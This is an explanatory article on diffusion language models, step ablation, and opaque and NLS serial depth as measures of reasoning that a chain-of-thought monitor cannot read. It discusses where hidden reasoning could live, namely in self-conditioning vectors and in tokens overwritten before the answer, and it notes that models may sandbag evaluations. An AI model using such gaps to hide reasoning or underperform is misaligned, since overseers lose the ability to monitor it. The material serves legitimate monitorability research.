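# Measuring hidden sequential computation in diffusion language models by step ablation

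## How diffusion language models generate text, and what latent serial depth means

A diffusion language model generates a block of text by revising the whole block several times. It starts from noise, and each pass through the network brings the block closer to finished text. Because many passes happen before the text is final, the model may compute intermediate results that never appear in the final text. Step ablation is a way to estimate how long these hidden chains of computation are. An experimenter removes or alters some passes, holds everything else fixed, and checks which tasks the model then fails.

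Most language models are autoregressive. They break text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produce the tokens one at a time from left to right. For each new token the network reads everything so far and computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, and a sampling rule picks one entry. The probability of a text of N tokens is then the product

p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_N | x₁, …, x_{N−1}),

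and no later token can change an earlier one.

A diffusion model works on a canvas, a block of token positions that it refines together. Each denoising step consists of one forward pass of the network over the canvas, followed by a rule that updates the tokens. The step budget, T, is the number of steps allowed for one canvas. Diffusion models are attractive mainly for their speed. According to Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained*, an autoregressive model serving a single user spends most of its time loading weights from memory while its arithmetic units are idle, and a diffusion model can use those units to process many positions at once.

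Developers add noise to text in two ways. Masked diffusion replaces tokens with a special mask symbol, while uniform-state diffusion replaces them with tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary.

### One denoising step in a masked model

*Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu et al., 2025) introduced LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. Its network is a transformer, a stack of layers in which attention lets each position use information from other positions. In an autoregressive transformer, a position can use only the positions to its left, but in LLaDA it can use those on both sides. During training, a random share of the tokens in each text is masked, and the network learns to predict them from the rest.

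To generate a response, LLaDA starts with the prompt followed by a canvas of masks. Each step then runs as follows:

1. The network reads the prompt and the canvas and computes, for every masked position, a probability for each vocabulary entry.
2. The sampler takes the most probable token at each masked position and records its probability as a confidence score.
3. The sampler keeps the most confident predictions, as many as the schedule calls for, and puts masks back over the others.

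Committing a token means fixing it so that later steps treat it as given. LLaDA commits tokens permanently, because a token that is already visible gets a confidence of 1 and is never remasked. Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, gave LLaDA 64 steps for a response of 128 positions, or two new tokens per step.

In *Dream 7B*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) built a masked model of the same kind from an autoregressive one, Qwen2.5. An autoregressive network learns to predict the token at position i + 1 from its internal state at position i. Dream keeps that offset so that retraining changes the inherited weights as little as possible. The denoising loop is otherwise much like LLaDA's.

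Within a step, the model predicts each word independently of the others. If a sentence could end in either "New York" or "Los Angeles", a step that samples both words at once may produce "New Angeles", because neither choice takes the other into account. This kind of inconsistency is called factorization error. Extra steps reduce it even on tasks that need no reasoning, so better output from more steps is weak evidence of hidden sequential computation.

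The bottleneck is everything that passes from one denoising step to the next. In LLaDA and Dream, only the canvas passes. Each position on it is either visible or masked, as *DSL-LLaDA* (2026) describes it. The network computes rich internal states for every position, including those still masked, but the sampler discards them at the end of the step. Rozonover, Minniti and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Relay Representations for Forward-Thinking Discrete Diffusion Models*, call this the hard reset problem.

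A step that commits no token therefore gives the next step no new information. If LLaDA has 128 positions and 256 steps, for example, its schedule commits a new token only at every second step. After an idle step the canvas is unchanged, and the network takes no other changing input, not even the step number, so the next pass repeats the same calculation and makes the same predictions. Steps beyond the number of positions increase running time without adding depth.

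Permanent commitment also limits what can stay hidden, because an intermediate result can pass from one step to the next only as a token that remains in the finished text. The order in which positions are filled could carry a little more information, and the final text does not show that order.

Some newer masked models relax this rule. *LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026), presented in versions with 16 and 100 billion parameters, can overwrite tokens that are already visible. Its sampler fills a masked position when the leading candidate's probability exceeds one threshold, and replaces a visible token when a different candidate's probability exceeds a second threshold. Positions that pass neither test stay unchanged, so if none passes, the next pass receives the same input. The sampler of Rozonover and colleagues avoids this stall by accepting the most probable prediction when none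 qualifies. With overwriting, an intermediate result can be visible for a few steps and influence later ones, then be replaced before the response is finished, so a reader may be unable to recover it from the response.

Researchers have also deliberately widened the bottleneck. Zhong and colleagues compared LLaDA's final-layer states in consecutive steps on ten grade-school math problems and found a cosine similarity of roughly 0.96 to 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. Much of each pass therefore rebuilds what the previous pass already had. They then added a path that carries those states from one pass to the next. With 256 positions and 256 passes, the instruction-tuned LLaDA's accuracy on the math benchmark GSM8K rose from 78.6 to 83.5 percent. Training only the new parts gave 80.1 percent, so most of the gain came from training the rest of the network too. A masked model with such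 a path carries more than tokens between steps, so findings about hidden chains in the original LLaDA do not carry over to it.

### One denoising step in DiffusionGemma

Google DeepMind made DiffusionGemma by retraining an autoregressive model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, and released the weights in 2026. The model has 25.2 billion parameters, of which about 3.8 billion are active at a time. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes the full sampler, and *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) describes what passes between the sampler's steps.

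Before denoising begins, the network processes the prompt once and stores the results for use in later passes. The sampler then fills a canvas of 256 positions with random tokens from a vocabulary of about 262,000.

Each forward pass takes in the canvas and a self-conditioning vector for each position. These vectors are zero at the first step. A small network transforms each vector, and the model adds the result to the embedding of the token at that position, which is the list of numbers that represents the token inside the network. Attention runs in both directions across the canvas. The pass outputs a score, called a logit, for every vocabulary entry at every position.

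The sampler divides the logits by a temperature, which falls in a straight line from 0.8 toward 0.4 over a budget of 48 steps. The softmax function turns the results into probabilities. Temperatures below 1 shift probability toward the leading candidates, and the shift grows stronger as the steps go on. From these sharpened probabilities the sampler computes the self-conditioning vectors for the next step:

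S = softmax(ℓ / τ) · W_E

Here ℓ is the table of logits, τ is the temperature, and W_E is the embedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary entry. The vector at each position is an average of the token embeddings, weighted by probability. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, the vector is 0.6 times the embedding of "cat" plus 0.4 times the embedding of "dog".

The sampler uses the same probabilities to draw a candidate token at each position, independently of the others, and then uses entropy to choose which candidates to accept. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability. The sampler accepts candidates in order of increasing entropy for as long as the entropies of the accepted positions, excluding the largest, add up to no more than 0.1. If five positions have entropies of 0.01, 0.03,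 0.05, 0.20 and 0.90, the sampler accepts the first four, because the three smallest add up to 0.09. Accepting the fifth would bring the sum to 0.29. The rule keeps factorization error down by limiting how strongly the accepted tokens can depend on one another.

The sampler puts a new random token at every position it did not accept, which is called renoising. It ranks all 256 positions again at each step, so it may replace a token that it accepted at the previous step.

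The model can settle later positions on the canvas before earlier ones. When Engels and colleagues asked it to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, it put nearly all its probability on padding at every position past 55 after a single step, while the words were still uncertain. The finished answer was 50 tokens long.

The loop stops early when the mean entropy over the canvas is at most 0.005 and the most probable tokens are the same as in the previous step. The model averages about 12 steps out of a maximum of 48. The output is the most probable token at each position in the last pass, so it contains no leftover random tokens. The network then reads the finished canvas into its stored context, and that canvas never changes again. A new canvas starts from random tokens, with the self-conditioning vectors reset to zero.

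DiffusionGemma's bottleneck thus consists of 256 tokens and 256 vectors. The vectors matter at positions where the sampler has rejected the candidate. The canvas holds a random token there, so only the vector carries the prediction to the next pass. If the prediction at a position is split between "cat" and "dog", the position can fail the entropy test step after step, but each pass still receives the previous estimate and can improve on it.

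| Model | What passes to the next step | Can a token vanish before the end? | What remains where the sampler accepts no prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, Dream | The canvas | No | A mask |
| LLaDA2.1 | The canvas | Yes, by overwriting | The mask or token already there |
| DiffusionGemma | The canvas and one vector per position | Yes, by renoising or replacement | A random token, plus a vector that holds the prediction |

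*Continuous diffusion language models* (Dieleman, 2026) calls ordinary diffusion sampling stateless because each step depends only on the visible canvas. Self-conditioning changes this by also giving the network its previous prediction, which acts as a memory separate from the text. Its purpose was to avoid redundant work. Successive predictions tend to be similar, so the network can correct its last estimate instead of predicting from scratch.

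### The necessity argument

Such a memory matters for AI safety because one method of oversight depends on models having to write out their reasoning. Reasoning models produce a chain of thought, or written reasoning, before they answer, and developers can have an automated monitor read it for signs of misbehavior. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives a structural reason to expect the chain of thought to contain information useful to the monitor.

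Information in a transformer moves only from lower layers to higher ones, even when attention carries it from earlier positions to later ones. A result computed in layer 20 can feed layer 21 at a later position, but it can reach layer 3 there only if the sampler turns the network's output into a token and the network reads that token back in. Because the number of layers is fixed, a chain of dependent steps that is too long for them must pass through written tokens at some point.

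Korbak and colleagues add the premise that models, because they are trained on an enormous amount of human text, tend to use words in their ordinary meanings, even in their own reasoning. From the two premises they derive what they call the externalized reasoning property: on sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and people can by default understand it. They distinguish this necessity from a propensity to think aloud when the task does not require it. Training can weaken that propensity much more easily than it can get around the limits of the architecture.

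The argument's proponents list several limits to it, even for autoregressive models. The written part of the reasoning may look harmless while the incriminating part stays inside the network. Some harmful acts need little reasoning. And the more a network can do in a single pass, the fewer tasks require it to write out its reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) cites the gains recent frontier models have already made on tasks without a chain of thought as a reason to doubt the future of chain-of-thought monitoring.

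Repeated denoising undermines the structural premise. In DiffusionGemma, self-conditioning vectors carry the top layer's output at one step into the bottom layer at the next, so up to 48 passes can run in sequence before any word of the canvas is final. Engels and colleagues calculate that the longest stretch of computation without a readable state is up to 28.6 times as long as in the corresponding Gemma model if the states between steps count as unreadable, and 1.1 times as long if they count as readable.

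Gemma 4 needs 256 sequential passes to write 256 tokens, while DiffusionGemma usually needs about 12, so DiffusionGemma does not do more sequential work overall. Gemma 4 links each pass to the next through a token that stays in the text, whereas DiffusionGemma can use a vector or a token that later disappears.

The necessity argument holds for LLaDA with one change. The links in its chain of reasoning are tokens that stay, but they can be anywhere on the canvas, so the working for an answer can come after the answer in the text. The argument also applies between DiffusionGemma canvases, because only finished text passes from one canvas to the next, so a chain that never appears in the text has to fit within the denoising steps of one canvas. Engels and colleagues warn that future models may have much longer canvases, with room for complex reasoning in a single one.

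### Permitted, used and unreadable depth

A model's effective latent serial depth is the longest chain of dependent steps it performs without writing the intermediate results in its final text. Steps are dependent when each requires the result of the one before, so parallel work cannot shorten the chain. The architecture limits how long the chain can be, but a trained model may stay far below that limit. Step ablation aims to measure the length the model actually reaches.

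Suppose a table maps each digit to another digit, and the task is to start at 4, apply the table six times in succession, and write only the final digit. A diffusion model with self-conditioning can do two lookups per pass and has a step budget of 12 passes, so its architecture and budget allow a chain of 24 lookups. If the model finishes the six lookups in three passes and uses the other nine to make the answer more certain, its effective latent serial depth on this task is six lookups, because it doesn't write any of the five intermediate digits.

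How much of this chain is unreadable depends on the states between the passes. If the leading candidate at the answer position is always the digit reached so far, an observer who inspects the self-conditioning vectors can read the chain after the second and fourth lookups, and the longest unreadable stretch is two lookups. If the vectors held the same digits in a form that nobody could decode, the stretch would be all six lookups, even though the response would be identical.

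If the model had written out every digit along the way, its effective latent serial depth would have dropped to one lookup, even with the same architecture and budget. The number of denoising steps doesn't directly give the depth either. In the example, the model ran 12 steps, three of which advanced the six-lookup chain.

Computation that is absent from the final text is therefore not necessarily opaque. Removing passes can show that a model relied on them, but determining whether a person could have read the states passed between them requires examining those states directly.

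Engels and colleagues describe a case that has one of these properties without the other. They asked DiffusionGemma to continue a Fibonacci-like sequence, where each term follows from earlier terms, and to write "Gold" in place of any 3 in the units digit. The model often produced the 3 first, used it to work out the next terms, and replaced it with "Gold" once those terms had settled. The 3 was a necessary intermediate result that does not appear in the response, but it is plainly legible among the leading predictions at the intermediate steps. A monitor that reads only the response would miss it, while reading the predictions at every step would reveal it but require a much longer input. This is one hand-picked task, on which the replacement sometimes failed, so it shows that such intermediate results occur, but not how often.

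The same researchers found a case where the response included the model's reasoning, but the model wrote it out of order. They asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told the model to put the answer before the reasoning. At step 4 the model's leading answer was 9. Over the next three steps it filled in reasoning further along the canvas, including the square roots of the endpoints, and the answer changed to 8, which is correct. An autoregressive model would have had to fix the answer before writing any of this reasoning, but here the reasoning shaped the answer. Because the reasoning appears in the response, those steps do not count toward effective latent serial depth.

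## The upper limit set by the architecture

A model's architecture and step budget limit how long its hidden chains of computation can be, and researchers can calculate this limit without running the model. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) counts elementary operations rather than layers, because it is unclear what counts as a layer. A normalization operation, for example, could be its own layer or part of a neighboring one. Layers also differ in how much sequential work they involve, with an attention layer requiring more than a plain matrix multiplication.

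### Circuit depth

A circuit breaks a calculation into simple operations called gates. Each wire carries one number from one gate to another, and the wires never form a loop. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow gates that combine two numbers by an associative operation, such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger of the two. They also allow gates that apply a function to a single number, such as a square root or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

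The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. Gates that do not depend on each other can operate at the same time, so with enough processors the running time depends on the depth, not the total number of gates. Depth therefore measures the part of a calculation that parallel hardware cannot shorten.

Many different circuits can compute the same function. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the depth of a neural network as the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size:

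Depth(f_θ) = min over circuits C of (length of the longest path in C)

Here f_θ is the function the network computes with weights θ, and C ranges over the circuits that compute f_θ using a number of gates at most polynomial in the number of parameters. The size limit excludes giant lookup tables, which list the output for every possible input and can be shallow.

Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is probably intractable. But any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. The network's own sequence of operations is almost such a circuit, and needs adjusting only where an operation takes more than two inputs. For example, a circuit adds n numbers in pairs, which takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up. Eight numbers take three rounds, with four parallel additions in the first, two in the second and one in the third.

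Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the count with a small network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies ReLU. The layers contribute as follows:

- **First hidden layer:** one multiplication and one ReLU, for a depth of 2. There is only one input, so there is nothing to add up.
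- **Second hidden layer:** one multiplication, two rounds of addition for the four products, and one ReLU, for a depth of 4.
- **Output:** one multiplication and two rounds of addition, for a depth of 3.

The total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Width adds little to it. With eight neurons in each hidden layer, both sums would need one more round, and the depth would be 11. A third hidden layer of four neurons would add 4.

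The same accounting works for a full language model. Gemma 3 1B, a small autoregressive model from Google, has 26 transformer blocks. In 22 of them, attention covers a window of 512 tokens, and each of these blocks has a depth of 169. The other four attend to the whole context, and each has a depth of 181 when the context is at its maximum of 32,768 tokens. Turning tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into scores at the end adds 48, for a total depth of 4,490. Doubling the context would add only 8, because attention sums over the tokens in pairs.

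### From one pass to a whole generation

To produce text, a model runs many passes, each of which uses the output of earlier ones. Opaque serial depth measures the longest stretch of this process that people cannot read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues bound it with the following algorithm:

1. Treat the whole generation as one large circuit, in which the outputs of each pass feed the inputs of later passes.
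2. Mark the nodes that people can interpret, including the overall inputs and outputs.
3. From each marked node, trace every path backward until it reaches another marked node. At each operation on the way, add the operation's own depth to that of the deepest path leading into it.
4. Take the largest total found from any marked node.

In an autoregressive model, every pass ends in a readable token, so the search never goes back further than one pass. The opaque serial depth is therefore the depth of a single pass at the longest context, however much text the model writes. For a diffusion model, the result depends on whether the states between denoising steps count as interpretable in step 2. If they do, the search also stops after one pass; otherwise it continues through every denoising step on the canvas.

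Because the calculation is tedious by hand, the same researchers released a program that does it from a model's code in seconds. For the Gemma 3 models, its results are about 28 percent higher than the hand-calculated ones. The program follows the code as written and misses shortcuts. For instance, when code sums six products and then adds a constant, the program counts a depth of 5, although including the constant in the original sum would give a depth of 4.

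### The figures for DiffusionGemma

Engels and colleagues ran this program on DiffusionGemma and the Gemma 4 models with a context of 256,000 tokens. Gemma 4 26B A4B, DiffusionGemma's parent model, has an opaque serial depth of at most 21,235. The limit for DiffusionGemma is 608,016 if the bottleneck is opaque and all 48 steps run, which is 28.6 times the parent's limit. If the bottleneck is readable, it is 23,571, or 1.1 times the parent's limit.

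The ratio of 28.6 describes the worst case. The sampler usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, and Engels and colleagues estimate that the usual depth may be about a third of the maximum. Their two figures also allow a more precise estimate, which does not appear in their paper. Every denoising step repeats the same kind of pass, so suppose that each one adds the same depth. The difference between 48 steps and one step then gives the depth per step:

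(608,016 − 23,571) / 47 = 12,435

Subtracting one step from the single-step figure leaves 11,136, so the depth for T steps is

D(T) = 11,136 + 12,435 T

The division by 47 leaves no remainder, as expected if the relation is linear. The table gives the formula's results for the usual step counts.

| Model and assumption | Denoising steps | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Multiple of Gemma 4 26B A4B |
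|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | None | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, readable bottleneck | Any number | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, opaque bottleneck | 12 (calculated from the formula) | 160,356 | 7.6 |
| DiffusionGemma, opaque bottleneck | 16 (calculated from the formula) | 210,096 | 9.9 |
| DiffusionGemma, opaque bottleneck | 48 | 608,016 | 28.6 |

If the bottleneck is opaque, a typical canvas allows about eight to ten times as much unreadable sequential computation as a Gemma pass. These figures apply to a single canvas, because finished text separates each canvas from the next.

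However, the program inflates all of these scores by counting a sorting step in mixture-of-experts models as sequential work. In these models, each token uses only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Purely for efficiency, the code sorts the tokens by expert so that each expert can process its share in one batch, then restores the original order. Counting the sort makes Gemma 4 26B A4B score higher than the larger Gemma 4 31B, which has no experts and scores 13,750.

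The inflation probably does not cancel out of the ratio, because a Gemma pass over 256,000 tokens involves far more sorting than a denoising pass over 256 canvas positions. That would explain why an extra denoising step adds only 12,435 while a full Gemma pass counts for 21,235, even though the underlying networks are nearly the same. Without the sort, Gemma's figure would probably fall by a larger share than DiffusionGemma's, and the ratio for 48 steps would rise from 28.6 toward 48. Engels and colleagues reach a similar result by hand, finding that as models grow, the opaque case is approximately T times as deep as the corresponding Gemma model.

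### NLS depth

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, has proposed a stricter version of the measure. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) calls it NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. A computation has an NLS depth of at most D if some admissible circuit represents it with no path between interpretable nodes longer than D.

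An admissible circuit has at most 10²⁶ gates, and each gate can apply any function to two 32-bit values to produce a third. The circuit may differ from the network in harmless ways, such as how it rounds numbers, but a shallower model that only matches the network's benchmark scores does not represent it.

These gates are more powerful than those of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, so the same model has a lower calculated depth. For Gemma 3 1B, Sheffield and colleagues calculate a bound of 1,954, less than half of 4,490. Their circuit saves depth by fitting two of Gemma's 16-bit values on one wire, merging successive operations on the same pair of values into a single gate, and computing normalization factors alongside other work. The two methods count depth differently, so only ratios within one method are informative. The researchers therefore recommend that companies with secret architectures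 report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth.

For a standard transformer they give an approximate formula:

NLS depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the length of the vector that represents each token, and S is the number of tokens in the context. The half-brackets mean rounding up. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, vectors of length 1,152 and a context of 32,768 tokens, so the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. This is close to the detailed result, even though the formula assumes that every layer attends to the whole context and most of the model's layers do not.

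Conventional scaling adds NLS depth slowly because, by the formula, doubling the length of the vectors adds only 4 per layer. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the NLS depth of conventional models will grow by a factor of about 1.22 a year. At that rate, it would take about ten years to grow by a factor of 7.6, which is DiffusionGemma's multiple at 12 steps.

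The more important difference from the earlier measure is a fixed rule for what counts as interpretable. A node must meet these conditions:

- **Natural-language origin:** Pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable material at that node. Code, images and audio qualify as well as text.
- **No expanded output space:** The node produces only tokens that got their meaning from pretraining, apart from special markers with a known purpose, such as the end of a text.
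- **No change in the type of data:** Developers have not modified the model to use those tokens as a code for something else, such as its own internal states.

The researchers also require that training not backpropagate through the node from later computation, though they consider this condition mostly implied by the others. Backpropagation works out how each weight should change to reduce the model's error. If it passed through the node, the node's output could drift toward whatever helps the next pass, with no link to what the words mean.

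Under these rules, LLaDA and Dream have low NLS depth. Only the canvas carries over between their steps, and it counts as interpretable, so the longest opaque path is a single forward pass. Continuous diffusion models such as Plaid have high NLS depth because they carry noisy embeddings from step to step. Models that refine vectors in parallel with the text, such as CADD and DiffusionGemma, also have high NLS depth. Sheffield and colleagues give no figure for DiffusionGemma, but for averaged token embeddings they multiply the depth of a forward pass by the number of steps.

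They have some reservations about treating LLaDA and Dream leniently. Because a denoising step can change text across the whole canvas, they suspect that the intermediate states will be harder to follow than a chain of thought written in order, especially after heavy reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful outputs. One remedy they discuss is to count a state as interpretable only if each pass produces just a few tokens. That would put most diffusion language models in the high-depth group, including those that carry only tokens from one step to the next.

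### Whether the self-conditioning vectors are readable

The disagreement over DiffusionGemma is about its self-conditioning vectors, which are probability-weighted averages of token embeddings. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest judging such a state by testing whether people, or models used in their place, can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the state alone, or by looking at what training rewarded. A state that training pushed to resemble human text should keep ordinary meanings, though less reliably if training also rewarded other things, such as solving hard problems.

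Under the second method, the intermediate outputs of text diffusion models count as interpretable. Training typically applies one denoising step to a noisy text and rewards the network for recovering the original. The argument depends on training with only one step. If several steps ran before the output was scored, training would also make the earlier outputs useful to the later steps, which could pull them away from ordinary language.

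They extend this judgment to chains of thought made of averaged tokens, arguing that the averages are still based on tokens and the training is unchanged. They concede that an averaged token can hold many more possibilities than a single token, which could make it much harder to use for monitoring, but cite evidence that only a few lines of reasoning matter in practice.

Sheffield and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about the same kind of state. A model never receives an average of several embeddings in ordinary pretraining, and the average has no clear counterpart in language. Such an average therefore expands the output space and fails their second condition, even if every token in it is an ordinary word.

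DiffusionGemma fits neither description perfectly. Part of the case for averaged tokens is that the model's training has not changed, but Google retrained DiffusionGemma to take vectors as input. Still, its vectors stay closely tied to the vocabulary. Engels and colleagues also found experimentally that the model's benchmark scores held up when they kept only the leading tokens in each vector. They conclude from this, in their summary *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters* (2026), that the states between steps are interpretable.

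Their evidence covers one model and a particular set of tasks, and it comes from the company that built the model. They call the argument "not airtight" and warn that the label "interpretable" could make deceptive or opaque reasoning look harmless. They also expect that different training, such as a large amount of reinforcement learning on final outcomes, could make future models' states much harder to read.

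Sheffield and colleagues accept that researchers can often work out what DiffusionGemma's vectors encode, but they think such analysis is unlikely to replace a readable chain of thought and will probably work less well on larger models. They also want a measure that developers can apply before training, while the architecture is still easy to change, rather than one that requires experiments on the finished model.

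However, because NLS depth does not depend on what a model learns after pretraining, it classifies a chain of thought as readable even when reinforcement learning has made it unintelligible, and DiffusionGemma's vectors as opaque even when researchers can decode them. NLS depth is therefore better suited to comparing designs, while the ratio of 1.1 describes one trained model and needs new evidence whenever the training changes.

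Both groups agree that a person can read a model's intermediate states without understanding the process that produces them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a diffusion model whose canvas reads "The answer is 8" at one step and "The answer is 7" at the next. An observer can tell that the model's best guess has changed but not why. Engels and colleagues call understanding the states variable transparency and understanding the process algorithmic transparency. They consider DiffusionGemma less algorithmically transparent than comparable autoregressive models because any position on the canvas can influence any other.

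### Why a limit is not a measurement

The dispute matters less for step ablation than for monitoring, because effective latent serial depth does not depend on whether anyone can read the intermediate results. The upper limit on this depth for DiffusionGemma therefore includes all the denoising steps on a canvas, even if the vectors are perfectly readable. The limit for LLaDA is much lower because committed tokens stay in the text.

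Opaque serial depth and effective latent serial depth can differ in models that overwrite visible tokens, such as LLaDA2.1. Sheffield and colleagues do not count text editing as an increase in NLS depth, since each intermediate version is still text. But if the model overwrites a chain of intermediate results, its opaque serial depth is still one pass, while its effective latent serial depth could be several passes.

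Neither kind of limit measures how much depth a model uses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' program calculates its bound from the architecture alone, so a network with DiffusionGemma's design and random weights would have the same bound of 608,016, although it could not do any task. A step that only makes a settled answer more certain also adds as much to the bound as one that advances the calculation.

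DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an autoregressive model with publicly available weights, is an extreme example. Each of its 61 layers runs two normalization procedures that repeat a small calculation many times, each adding about 100 to the model's NLS depth. Across all layers, they contribute 12,200. Yet each procedure takes in only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it cannot reason. Sheffield and colleagues regard the result as a flaw in their definition. Without these procedures, the deepest remaining path is 25 percent shorter.

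Circuit depth and effective latent serial depth also have different units. Circuit depth counts gates, whereas effective latent serial depth counts steps of a task, such as lookups in a table, and there is no general way to convert between them. One lookup might take a trained network two layers or ten, depending on how it learned to do it, and most of the gates in a pass may be used for grammar or formatting.

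If LLaDA solves a problem that needs more sequential work than one pass can provide, the intermediate results must have passed through the canvas, and an experimenter should look for them among the tokens there. DiffusionGemma's upper limit is so high that it rules out very little. But the model may not come near that limit, and *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning?* (2026) found no evidence of complex opaque reasoning in the vectors.

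Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) therefore suggests that companies could report how well a model performs without a chain of thought, either alongside depth or instead of it. This measure more closely reflects the depth a model uses, but is harder to take fairly. A model may fail because it did not try hard enough or because it is deliberately underperforming. Training it on similar tasks first can address this, but Sheffield and colleagues point out that heavy training may also teach it new abilities.

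Engels and colleagues leave open whether DiffusionGemma does much better than autoregressive models on problems that require many sequential steps and allow no written reasoning. Even if it does, experimenters would have to vary the number of denoising steps to find out how many the advantage depends on. They would need to do this on tasks where they know how long a chain of computation the answer requires.

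## What extra denoising steps can compute in theory

Theorists have published two sets of results that seem to contradict each other. One implies that a diffusion model can solve harder problems when it runs more denoising steps. The other implies that extra steps, however many there are, add only a constant amount of sequential computation. An experimenter who varies the number of steps should expect very different curves depending on which set applies. Both sets describe how the required circuit depth grows with input length, not the depth of any one network.

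### Circuit classes

A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so theorists use a family of circuits, one for each input length N. The number of gates may grow no faster than a fixed power of N. The gates work on bits. In the AC and TC classes, one gate can read any number of wires, so an AND of a thousand bits has depth 1.

| Class | Depth allowed | Example problem |
|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | Constant, with AND, OR and NOT gates | Does a given symbol occur anywhere in a text? |
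| TC⁰ | Constant, with threshold gates as well | Is the number of 1s in a string of bits even? |
| ACᵈ | Order (log N)ᵈ, with AND, OR and NOT gates | For d = 1: does a route connect two points in a network of one-way streets? |
| NC | Any fixed power of log N | What is the solution of a system of linear equations? |

A threshold gate checks whether at least a set number of its inputs are 1, so it lets a circuit count. Without such gates, no constant-depth circuit of polynomial size can determine whether the number of 1s in its input is even.

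In the street problem, one round of AND and OR gates finds every pair of points connected by a route of at most two streets. The next round joins those pairs to find routes of up to four streets, and the one after that finds routes of up to eight. Because the maximum length doubles each round, the number of rounds needed grows with the logarithm of the number of points, and ten rounds are enough for a thousand points.

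NC contains the problems that parallel hardware can speed up dramatically. Most theorists believe that it leaves out some problems in P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The standard candidate is the circuit value problem, which is to compute the output of a given circuit on a given input. Nobody has proved that this problem is outside NC, so the claims below about unavoidable sequential work depend on conjectures like this one.

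Combining permutations is another useful problem for comparing the theorems. A permutation of five objects is a way of rearranging them, and there are 120 such permutations. Given a list of N permutations, the task is to find the single permutation that has the same effect as applying them all in order. A circuit can combine neighboring permutations in pairs, just as it adds numbers, so the number of rounds grows as log N. If standard conjectures hold, no TC⁰ circuit can do the task.

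### Masked diffusion as a looped transformer

Svete and Sabharwal (2025), in *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, worked out which classes of problems an idealized masked diffusion model can solve. In their model, one transformer, the planner, chooses which positions to fill at each step, and another, the predictor, chooses the tokens. The planner may also choose a position that already holds a token, which the predictor then replaces.

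They compare this model with a padded looped transformer, which applies the same layers to its own internal state again and again and has blank positions as scratch space. A looped transformer can easily imitate a diffusion model by doing the work of the planner and the predictor in each loop. The reverse is harder because only tokens pass between denoising steps. Svete and Sabharwal's solution is to write the internal state onto the canvas, one token for each entry of each vector, and have the next pass read it back. In symbols:

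MDM[T, P] ⊆ PLT[T, P]

PLT[T, P] ⊆ MDM[T, (N + P) · D]

MDM[T, P] is the set of problems that the diffusion model can solve in T steps on a canvas of P positions. PLT[T, P] is the set that a looped transformer can solve with T loops and P blank positions, and D is the length of its vectors. If the looped transformer's input and blanks take up 100 positions and D is 16, the diffusion model needs 1,600 positions to solve the same problems in the same number of steps. In principle, then, a model that discards its internal states after each step needs a larger canvas but no extra steps. A trained model is unlikely to use its canvas this way, since the tokens would store raw bits rather than text.

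The equivalence lets Svete and Sabharwal carry over known results about looped transformers:

- **A constant number of steps** gives exactly AC⁰, the same as a single pass of the network.
- **Order log N steps** are enough for every regular language, on a canvas about as long as the input. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognize in one reading. The permutation task has this form, because the machine only has to remember which of 120 arrangements it has reached.
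- **Order (log N)ᵈ steps** on a canvas of polynomial size give exactly ACᵈ. Taken over all d, this covers NC.
- **A polynomial number of steps** keeps the model within P. The model can copy an autoregressive chain of thought by writing one token per step, so a chain of T tokens takes T steps, though the canvas may have to be much larger.

They illustrate the benefit of parallel steps with an arithmetic expression that takes three steps in parallel and eleven in sequence. The following expression is a different one, chosen to give the same counts when each digit is a token:

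((2 + 3) × (1 + 4)) + ((6 + 5) × (7 − 4))

A diffusion model can write 5, 5, 11 and 3 in the first step, 25 and 33 in the second, and 58 in the third. An autoregressive model that writes the same seven results needs eleven passes, one for each digit. Sampling several digits at once causes no factorization error here, because the tokens already on the canvas determine every digit.

This difference leads to a formal separation. A diffusion model with log N steps can do the permutation task, but if the usual conjectures hold, an autoregressive transformer with only log N tokens of chain of thought cannot, because it stays within TC⁰. Svete and Sabharwal expect no such gain on the circuit value problem and others like it, because these problems do not divide into parallel parts.

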